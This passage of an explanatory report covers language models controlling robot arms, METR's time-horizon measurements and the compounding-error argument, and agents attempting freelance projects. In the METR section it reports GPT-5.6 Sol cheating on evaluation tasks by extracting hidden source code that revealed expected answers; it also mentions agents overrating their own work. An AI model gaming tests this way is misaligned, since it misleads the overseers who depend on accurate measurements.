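4. The arms move, new pictures and positions go into the context window, and the model chooses again. An attempt ends when the model stops it, the hardware fails or the model has used 40 actions.

A language model can also write a program that reads the robot's sensors and calls its controls. In July 2026, Anthropic compared several arrangements in which models wrote such programs, gave instructions to an existing policy, or trained a new one. A finished program can run without waiting for the language model, but it can handle only the situations it was written for. Some systems therefore keep revising the code during the task. One of them called its language model up to 66 times in a single attempt, according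 to *RHO*, a project that instead refines the code in simulation beforehand.

Waiting for the model is a serious drawback. In the simulated tests of *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), agents that directed the arms themselves made 21 to 26 movement calls per attempt, at about 20 seconds each. Ready-made tools for longer actions, such as pouring, reduced this to 3.5 to 10 calls, but each took 29 to 72 seconds. The tools made a bigger difference to success. Of 100 matched pairs of attempts, 40 succeeded only with the tools and 5 only without them. When Anthropic had models choose every movement, they would have failed many tests just by reacting too slowly, so Anthropic paused the simulator while they were thinking, which can't be done when a real object starts to fall.

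### Why handling objects stayed hard

The internet holds trillions of words but no comparable record of movement. Going by LeCun's estimate, a person would need about 500 million hours to read ten trillion tokens. The robotics company Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled, about 1,800 times less. The comparison is rough, because an hour of movement is not equivalent to an hour of reading. Plenty of video shows people using their hands, but it does not record forces or the commands that would make a robot's motors do the same thing.

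Demonstrations also mostly show successful attempts. If a gripper ends up a centimetre to one side, the next picture may look unlike anything in the training data. The model's next movement is then more likely to be wrong and may take the arm further off course.

Unfamiliar surroundings cause similar trouble. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies on simulated tasks, first in standard scenes and then with different lighting, backgrounds, clutter and objects. The best policy overall scored 22.0 out of 100 in the standard scenes and 1.6 in the altered ones. All but one of the others lost at least 64% of their score, and the exception had scored close to zero in the standard scenes.

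Practice is also slower and riskier with real robots. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times using only computing power. An attempt with a real arm takes minutes, someone has to put the objects back, and mistakes can break things. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on real arms after 33 attempts because, as Leet and colleagues recount, it kept issuing unsafe commands that damaged the equipment. Simulated robots can practise safely and in large numbers, but simulators may not capture everything that goes wrong on real robots, such as sagging arms and cameras that drift out of alignment.

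### Can cameras make up for the lack of touch?

Brooks bases an argument about touch on earlier successes of machine learning, such as speech recognition. Brooks points out that speech recognition systems learned from sound that engineers had first processed. The engineers cut the signal into overlapping pieces of about 25 milliseconds and split each piece into frequency bands, using methods from telephone research into what a listener needs to hear. In Brooks's view, learning worked because people had already found out which signals mattered and how to capture them. Nobody has done this for touch, although human hands are full of sensors. If that is right, a company that records only video is collecting the wrong data, and more of it will not help. In January 2026 Brooks was confident about this for the next ten years, but less sure of a further argument that learning might be the wrong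 approach altogether.

Recording people who control robots remotely solves only part of the problem. Brooks quotes his colleague, the roboticist Benjie Holson, as saying that operators get no force feedback at the wrist and can do little with a robot's fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses that the resulting movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is enough for folding a towel but not for most work with small parts.

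Companies that are scaling up demonstrations are betting that cameras and enough data can make up for the robots' lack of touch. In September 2025 Holson published 15 household challenges for humanoid robots, including hanging up a buttoned shirt and opening a door with a key, and expected them to take years. Within months one of these companies, Physical Intelligence, had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

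Completing a challenge once on video is much easier than doing it reliably. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that Physical Intelligence's robot succeeded in about 52% of attempts on average. The company had collected less than nine hours of data for most of the tasks. The robot could turn a key without force sensing, but it took about five times as long as a person. The company did not show it opening a lock it had not trained on.

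The human results in RoboDojo support Patel's view that existing hardware is good enough. Experts controlled the robots by moving a second, identical set of arms and completed every attempt at all 18 real-world tasks. The grippers and cameras were evidently adequate for those tasks, even though an operator feels little of what the robot is touching. But each expert had more than 1,500 hours of practice controlling robots this way and knew from a lifetime of handling things what to expect when objects touch.

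The RoboDojo tasks also suited simple grippers. Brooks's standard is the human hand, which can grasp things out of sight and move several small objects at once. At the start of 2026, he noted that no humanoid company had shown a robot doing this.

### Results on real arms

RoboDojo is a useful starting point because no company helps run its official tests, and three people score each attempt without knowing which policy produced it. For the real-world test, Chen's group chose 18 tasks, six for each of three types of two-armed robot. They supplied 100 demonstrations per task, 17.9 hours in all, and gave ten policies ten attempts at every task.

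In July 2026, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 ranked first, completing 12.8% of its attempts. The next best policy completed 7.2%, and one completed none. π0.5 stacked bowls six times out of ten and stood bottles upright five times out of ten. It failed every attempt at seven of the 18 tasks, including plugging in a charger and putting the cap on a pen.

These were all specialized robot policies. Leet and colleagues used six of the same tasks to test general language models on a different make of arm, with 20 attempts at each task. Models could earn partial credit. In one task, each of three objects placed in a safe earned 25%, and closing the lid earned the rest. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest average score, 48.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48.3%.

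Those scores are much higher than 12.8%, but they mostly reflect partly completed tasks. The scoring was also lenient, since a stage counted even if the model later undid it. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models tested, graded the recordings. The test comes mainly from Robocurve, which Y Combinator lists as a start-up that builds robot evaluations.

Five models completed the bowl-stacking task in at least 70% of attempts, and the other four in at most 25%. The stronger models were better at checking their grip. The bowls were too wide for the grippers, so every model correctly tried to pinch the rim. But the rim was so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether or not it was holding a bowl. A person would feel the difference. The stronger models lifted the bowl to find out, while the weaker ones often let go of a bowl they already had and tried again. The lack of touch did cause problems,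 as Brooks would expect, but some models could work without it.

Most models could identify the next step and recover from a failed movement. But they usually ran out of actions or made a mistake they could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach. They had particular trouble standing bottles upright. Across 180 attempts, models stood up a single bottle six times and never managed two. The bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach and the grippers could tilt only about 34 degrees, so the result is not directly comparable with π0.5's five out of ten.

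Speed and cost varied widely. GPT-6 Astra, on OpenAI's fastest service, completed a stage of a task every 1.1 minutes on average, at $4.51 a stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.38 a stage but took more than four minutes. Gemini 4 Argon completed about seven stages an hour. It sometimes spent so long reasoning with an arm held out that the arm overheated.

Models do better with more time. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, a September 2026 study by Jia and colleagues that Leet and colleagues summarize, used the same type of arm but also let GPT-6 Astra write and run programs. The model succeeded in at least 80% of attempts on seven of eight versions of tasks such as assembling parts, throwing at a target and folding towels. It needed tens of minutes and tens of dollars.

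Leet and colleagues found that, among models that set a new record when they came out, the average score doubled about every 54 days between July and October. That rate cannot continue for long because scores cannot exceed 100%, and one more doubling would raise 48% to 96%.

### What the November figures mean

The newest results are in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published on 23 November. Playground sells robot evaluations and so benefits from interest in the subject. It combines results from many benchmarks into an index, in which a policy rated *d* points above another has the following odds of outscoring it on the same benchmark:

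odds = 10^(*d*/400)

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rating of 2051, about 800 points above π0, the best policy of October 2024. This gives Astra odds of roughly 100 to 1 of getting a higher score than π0, which does not mean that it completes 100 times as many tasks. Language models took first and second place in the index, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

Playground also reports results that do not depend on the rating. It has followed five benchmarks since January 2025 and measured the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% over the next three months.

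On real robots, the best language model finished one in ten of the hardest tasks in the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, which appears to be Robocurve's version of the RoboDojo tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. Leet and colleagues also found that models rarely completed whole tasks, but they ran their test before GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out, so their results cannot confirm the one-in-ten figure.

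The time and cost seem to include failed attempts. Playground calculates that a model that finished nine in ten of these tasks would need about 3 minutes and $12 for each, "purely by failing less". A single attempt must therefore already take about 3 minutes and $12, and the model needs roughly ten attempts per success.

Playground projects that the leading system will reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September continues, but only about a quarter if progress returns to its two-year trend. The higher projection is very uncertain because it is based on only three months of results.

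### Simulated tasks

Researchers can run far more attempts in simulation, and results there have improved even faster. The table gives results on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks. Some researchers reported only completed attempts, and others reported only a score out of 100 that gives credit for partial progress.

| Date (2026) | System | Attempts completed | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
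| July | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, then the best specialized policy | 8.8% | 13.1 |
| September | DM0.5, then the best specialized policy | 19.3% | 24.9 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, choosing each movement | 22.5% | 29.0 |
| September | RoboDawn, after one demonstration | 47.2% | – |
| October | Programs written by Claude Sonnet 5.5 agents | – | 62.1 |
| July | Expert human operators | 76.0% | 80.4 |

The last two machine results measure somewhat different things. *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026) reports that RoboDawn completed 35.7% of attempts with no demonstration of the task, and that its results kept improving with more commands, up to 240. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds improving their programs on simulated tasks from the benchmark, and the finished programs could use π0.5 and a language model. The score of 62.1 therefore measures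 how well agents can engineer a controller for known tasks, and gives little evidence about their performance on unfamiliar ones.

GPT-6 Astra's success rate varied widely between tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that it did best when the difficulty lay in understanding the instruction. It succeeded in 60% of attempts to arrange blocks into the largest possible number and 40% of attempts to solve an equation with them, while no specialized policy reached 5% on either task. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best specialized policy, and never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time. Its success rate across all the benchmark's precision tasks was 4%.

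The ability is also new. With the same tools, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% of attempts, so most of the improvement came from the model.

The best models still fail harder tests. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) introduced a set of realistic simulated jobs in October, and three frontier models completed none of the 25 test tasks. Opus 5.5 completed 32% of an easier set. Models succeeded on 18% to 35% of tasks with robot arms fixed in place and did worse on robots with more joints to control, which suggests that results from tabletop arms may not carry over to humanoids.

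### What robots do at work

Most industrial robots repeat programmed movements and do not have to make decisions. Rivière and Denain reviewed robots that act on their own, and separated those shown only in demonstrations from those doing regular work. Their review dates from February 2026, before language models improved rapidly in the autumn.

Warehouses had the most established systems. Amazon's Vulcan arm moves many kinds of goods in and out of storage at close to human speed, and signals a person for help in the rare cases it cannot handle. It works in an area closed to people and can barely move from its position. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, but an employee has to move it into place first. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time.

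Robots have also done some narrower jobs for long periods. DYNA Robotics reported folding more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, 99% of which met the quality standard. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. The result is notable because the attached cables bend and twist, but the figure is the company's own. In both jobs, the robot handles similar objects in surroundings arranged to suit it.

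Demonstrations cover a much wider range of work. Figure released an unedited hour of video of a humanoid sorting packages with about 95% accuracy, at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed. That is better evidence than a short edited clip, but Rivière and Denain knew of no customer using the robot for that job. Figure has also shown a robot loading a dishwasher, a task LeCun used as an example of what machines could not do. The robot handled plates, bowls and glasses but no cutlery, and the company did not show it working in an unfamiliar kitchen.

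Homes are harder because every one is different and things keep moving. Physical Intelligence has shown robots folding clothes and tidying rooms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots succeeded 95% of the time with T-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. When tidying, they often needed more than one try. Rivière and Denain classed both jobs as tested in the laboratory, not as commercial products. No robot had cleaned a whole kitchen or cooked a complete simple meal from scratch.

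The robots that do work unsupervised in large numbers of homes have much simpler tasks, such as vacuuming floors and mowing lawns. One company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Brooks wrote in January that every company planning to put humanoids in customers' homes was relying on remote operators. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he wrote that by the summer he had still seen no solid demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person out of bed or onto a toilet. He had also seen no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a van into an ordinary house.

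Language models may eventually take over more of this work, but at $12 per attempt and ten attempts per success, they are far too expensive for folding towels. A warehouse also could not tolerate their mistakes at anything near that rate.

The claim that robots running on learned models handle unfamiliar objects much worse than people is still true, but the gap is narrowing. On real robot arms, people completed every RoboDojo task, while the best language model still fails most attempts at the hardest ones. No robot comes close to doing a wide range of manual work in unfamiliar places at human speed. Results have improved with almost every new set of models since July, both in simulation and on real hardware. In Playground's figures, the improvement includes precision tasks, which had shown no measurable progress in the previous year.

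Brooks's prediction about dexterity up to 2036 is stronger than the general claim, because these arms have simple grippers and none of the tests measures what a human hand can do with its fingers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was much more optimistic about humanoids in March 2025, when he called the remaining difficulty "a few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American. The rapid progress of language models makes that forecast more plausible than it was a year ago, but only for work that does not need human-like hands.

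## Do small errors add up and ruin long tasks?

A robot that knocks a bowl off the table cannot finish stacking the bowls, however well it does everything else. LeCun's argument about long answers treats every error as equally final. For an agent whose steps each go wrong with probability e, it puts the chance of completing n steps at:

(1 − e)ⁿ

An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong would complete 90% of 10-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and about one in 23,000 tasks of 1,000 steps. LeCun applied the formula to tokens, but it is more plausible for an agent's actions. A wrong command can delete a file, while an unexpected word rarely does harm.

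Under the formula, success falls to 50% after about 0.69/e steps, where e is the error rate per step. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task an agent can complete at a given success rate, and the formula sets no maximum on that length.

### What the formula assumes

One assumption is that errors are independent, so every step carries the same risk. Errors that cluster in certain tasks ruin fewer tasks than errors spread evenly over all of them. For example, an agent that has a 1% chance of error at every step completes 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks. If it instead makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 2% of steps wrong on the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks and 50% of 1,000-step tasks.

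The formula also assumes that the agent never repairs an error. If the agent checks each step, catches 90% of its errors and redoes those steps until they pass, about 0.1% of steps will still be wrong. It will then complete 90% of 100-step tasks but only 36% of 1,000-step tasks. The check makes tasks ten times as long feasible, but only a perfect check would stop the success rate from falling as tasks get longer. Proof checkers come close to that in mathematics, which helps explain how models have written correct proofs far longer than the formula would predict.

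### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known data on agents and long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it turns test results into a time horizon:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
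2. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. For a task that takes a person time t, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% horizon is h, because the formula gives 50% when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 80%, which works out as h/4^(1/β). If β is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

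A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. A model can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. Someone new to a project would need about as long as METR's professionals did, but an experienced employee might be much faster. Horizons in other fields can be very different. One of the original study's main authors wrote for METR in January 2026 that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about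 two minutes.

### The trend, and why recent readings are unreliable

The table shows some of the 50% horizons that METR published in January 2026, after enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
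| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. On the enlarged task suite, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 onward and every 89 days from 2024 onward.

The later figures depend on very few tasks. Only 31 tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. The results have also become more sensitive to how they are analysed as models pass more tasks. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, and recent 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 14.5 hours to about 12. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were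 unreliable with its current suite.

By June, even a measurement below 16 hours could be doubtful. METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these measurements robust.

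METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

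The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any particular model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in late November, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

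These horizons may not carry over to ordinary work. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but only very large errors in that conversion could explain the gap.

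### Is the risk of failure constant?

METR's data allow a test of the compounding argument. In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that a very simple model fitted them about as well as METR's own curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then:

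(1/2)^(t/h)

This is LeCun's formula with human minutes as the steps. The horizon h works like a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

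The model also predicts the 80% horizon, which should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

These are the figures METR first published, so GPT-5's horizon comes from the smaller suite. The March correction reduced the gap for Opus 4.6 but came nowhere near closing it. The original METR study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), also found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas Ord's model predicts about three times.

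A short 80% horizon means that success falls more gradually with task length than it would at a constant failure rate. GPT-5 failed more short tasks and fewer long ones than a constant rate would produce. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, a constant rate would give it a 6% chance of success, while a logistic curve through its two measured horizons gives 24%. The 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, though, because METR fits one two-parameter curve to all the results. A model that improves on very long tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

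Ord dropped the constant rate in February 2026. By then Fergus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use to describe how machines fail:

exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here, s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls over time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. At those values, the 80% horizon is between 0.15 and 0.28 times the 50% horizon, a range that includes the measured ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5. Ord accepted that the failure rate probably declines during a task.

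People's success falls even more slowly, with a κ of about 0.37 in Hamilton's analysis. In METR's data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. A constant failure rate would predict 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the length doubles, instead of squaring it.) The slower decline may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, but the group also included people of different abilities, and the strongest may account for most of the successes on long tasks.

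### Long tasks or hard tasks?

A similar mixture could explain the agents' results. In the earlier example, an agent made no errors on half of its tasks and got 2% of steps wrong on the other half. Of the runs that complete 100 steps without an error, 88% are on the error-free tasks. The average failure rate after step 100 is therefore much lower than at the start, even though the rate within each task stays the same.

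METR's repeated runs show that tasks do differ this much, and that GPT-5's success near its horizon depended largely on the task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came from a constant risk per minute, six runs of one of these tasks would all end the same way only 3% to 7% of the time.

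The length of a task can also be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated horizons for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose with length again. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 would therefore be much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The similar difficulty of two-minute and 30-minute tasks is hard to reconcile with a constant chance of failure per minute, which would make failure much more likely on the longer tasks.

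None of this shows whether the risk of failure rises or falls within a single task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the usual horizon curves cannot rule out a rising risk, but repeated runs provide some evidence. If the risk stayed constant during every task, an agent would pass both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it passes one run of a two-hour task. If it passes both one-hour runs more often, the second hour of a two-hour task must be riskier than the first.

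No model in METR's data showed a clear fall in risk by this test. For the five strongest models tested on the smaller suite, the risk appeared to rise. On the larger suite, three of five strong models showed a rise when Zhao compared runs launched at different times, but none of ten did when the analysis included only tasks that people had timed. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on longer. If longer tasks contain harder ideas, the risk per minute could rise even if mistakes don't accumulate.

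### What happens after a mistake

A more direct test is to give models the same kind of task at different lengths. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 attempts at computer-generated tasks. Success fell with length whenever the task was not trivial for the model. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the shape of LeCun's formula fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a certain length and then failing. The type of task affected the speed of the decline almost as much as the model did, so an agent has no single error rate to put into the formula.

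Errors can also make later errors more likely. Zhao cites a controlled experiment that Akshit Sinha and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. They gave models a long list of words, each with an assigned number. At every turn, the model had to look up the words it was given and add their numbers to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then put wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more mistakes the models made afterwards. Making the models larger did not solve the problem, but having them reason before each answer largely removed the effect. LeCun's formula can therefore be too optimistic for models without step-by-step reasoning, because their error rate grows during the task.

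Agents have become better at adapting after a mistake. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 runs by a later model. GPT-4 often repeated an action that had already failed, while the later model was much more likely to try something else. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information. An agent can repair only the errors it notices, and a failed software test is much easier to notice than a wrong assumption about what a customer wants. In the robot tests, too, the stronger models did better partly because they lifted a bowl to check whether they were holding it.

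Retrying a failed task helps less than it would if failures were independent. Suppose an agent can try a task six times and a perfect verifier picks out any success. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would succeed on 98% of tasks. GPT-5 would succeed on only about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, because it never completed the rest. Feedback can improve on plain repetition, but the gains may be small. In the Continual Learning Exam, the median improvement from feedback and a second attempt was only 5.3 percentage points.

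### How much of the argument is left

LeCun's formula still describes work in which every step matters and nobody catches the mistakes. It also explains why agents are limited to shorter tasks when they must be highly reliable. If the failure rate were constant, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about two minutes. The real one is probably shorter, since its 80% horizon was already shorter than a constant rate predicts. METR cannot measure 99% horizons, because that would require about 300 varied tasks of each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.

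The argument that small errors add up has not held up as a reason why language models must fail at long tasks. Although the exact figures are uncertain, the length of the tasks they can complete has grown from minutes to many hours since 2023, and they still produce text one token at a time. Agents do fail more often as tasks get longer, but much of the difference comes from particular tasks that they cannot do at all, and they can repair many of the errors they detect. How long a task they can complete therefore depends heavily on how good the checks on their work are. METR's tasks are unusually easy to check because they have clear success criteria, which most paid jobs lack.

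## How do agents do on whole jobs?

A paid job usually starts with a loose brief and a folder of files, and it ends when a client accepts the result. No program can score most such work, so researchers need human judges to test agents on it. In November 2026 the best agent still fell short of a professional on most freelance projects, but it succeeded more than 16 times as often as the best agent a year earlier.

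### Freelance projects

The best-known test of this kind is the Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, they collected 550 finished projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and kept 240 that were complete and of professional quality. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, advertisements, audio editing, data analysis and web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200; the mean time was 28.9 hours.

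An agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three evaluators compare it with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agree 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to get when nearly all the work is bad, because evaluators who reject almost everything will rarely disagree.

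The published rates correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240, which the last column gives.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
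| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July results are from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early coverage gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, for example in Clark (2026), *Import AI 464*, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports that the November results come from comparisons that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high score.

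Some of the improvement came from giving agents more resources. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 on each project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token. Agents also had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor if the project needed one, and a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, which they could operate by clicking and typing.

The Center also added a second agent to criticise the work, because agents tend to be too pleased with what they have made. The two agents work in a loop:

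1. The worker reads the brief and produces the files.
2. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. The worker revises the files in response.
4. The loop ends when the critic is satisfied or the money runs out.

The Center found that this improved the results but did not say by how much. The critic also has the same trouble as the worker when operating design software.

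In Scale Labs' analysis of the first agents, 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing. 45.6% were complete enough to judge but looked amateurish, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. The larger budgets in July were meant to let agents finish most projects, but some runs still reached the limit, so a few failures may reflect the spending cap more than the agent's ability.

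At these success rates, agents were not yet a bargain. If Fable 5 had reached its $150 limit on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, several times the median price of a freelancer. Many runs cost less than the limit, so the true cost was lower, but the client would also have had to sort the good results from the bad.

### How a success rate can rise so quickly

The rise in the success rate from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months could come from much smaller improvements in the quality of the work. Suppose a client has 20 requirements and rejects the work if any is missing. LeCun's formula for long tasks then applies, with requirements in place of steps. An agent would have to meet 83% of the requirements to succeed on 2.5% of projects, 91% to succeed on 15.8%, and 96% to succeed on 41.3%. The share it misses would have roughly halved each time, from 17% to 9% to 4%.

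These percentages are only illustrative, since the formula's assumptions are no more realistic here, but they help explain why agents can be nearly useless for a kind of work for years and then take over a good part of it within months. Clients may hardly notice the earlier improvement, because they still have to send back work that meets 91% of their requirements.

### Longer projects were not harder

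Agents fail more often on METR's tasks as those tasks get longer, but the Center found that agents did about as well or slightly better on Remote Labor Index projects that had taken freelancers longer. They could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game in real time, but they needed only minutes to finish others that would take a person hours, including some digital art and programming.

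The best agent had only 38 successes, so length could have a modest effect that the July results don't show. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that agents fail at whole jobs mainly because small errors add up. For freelance work, the kind of job seems to matter more than its length.

### Why automatic judges were too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center built an automatic judge, an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the new set. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, roughly the share human evaluators had passed. They then used it on two newer models without adjusting it further.

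| Model | Rate according to people | Rate according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

Even if the judge had passed every good project, people would have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work it passed and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 work. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can still show which of two agents is better.

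One architecture project shows how bad work got past evaluators. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and had no surface textures. An evaluator could discover this only by inspecting the 3D model in the right program, and agents are still poor at using such programs.

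OpenAI had a similar but much smaller problem with GDPval, its own test of professional work. According to the Center, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. Even a grader that agrees with people on most pieces of work can greatly overstate a low success rate.

### What freelance projects leave out

The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 fields. It leaves out physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client, and jobs whose results take months to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) reviewed this test and two others and concluded that their tasks were too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could replace a profession. Employees often have to work out for themselves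 what the task is.

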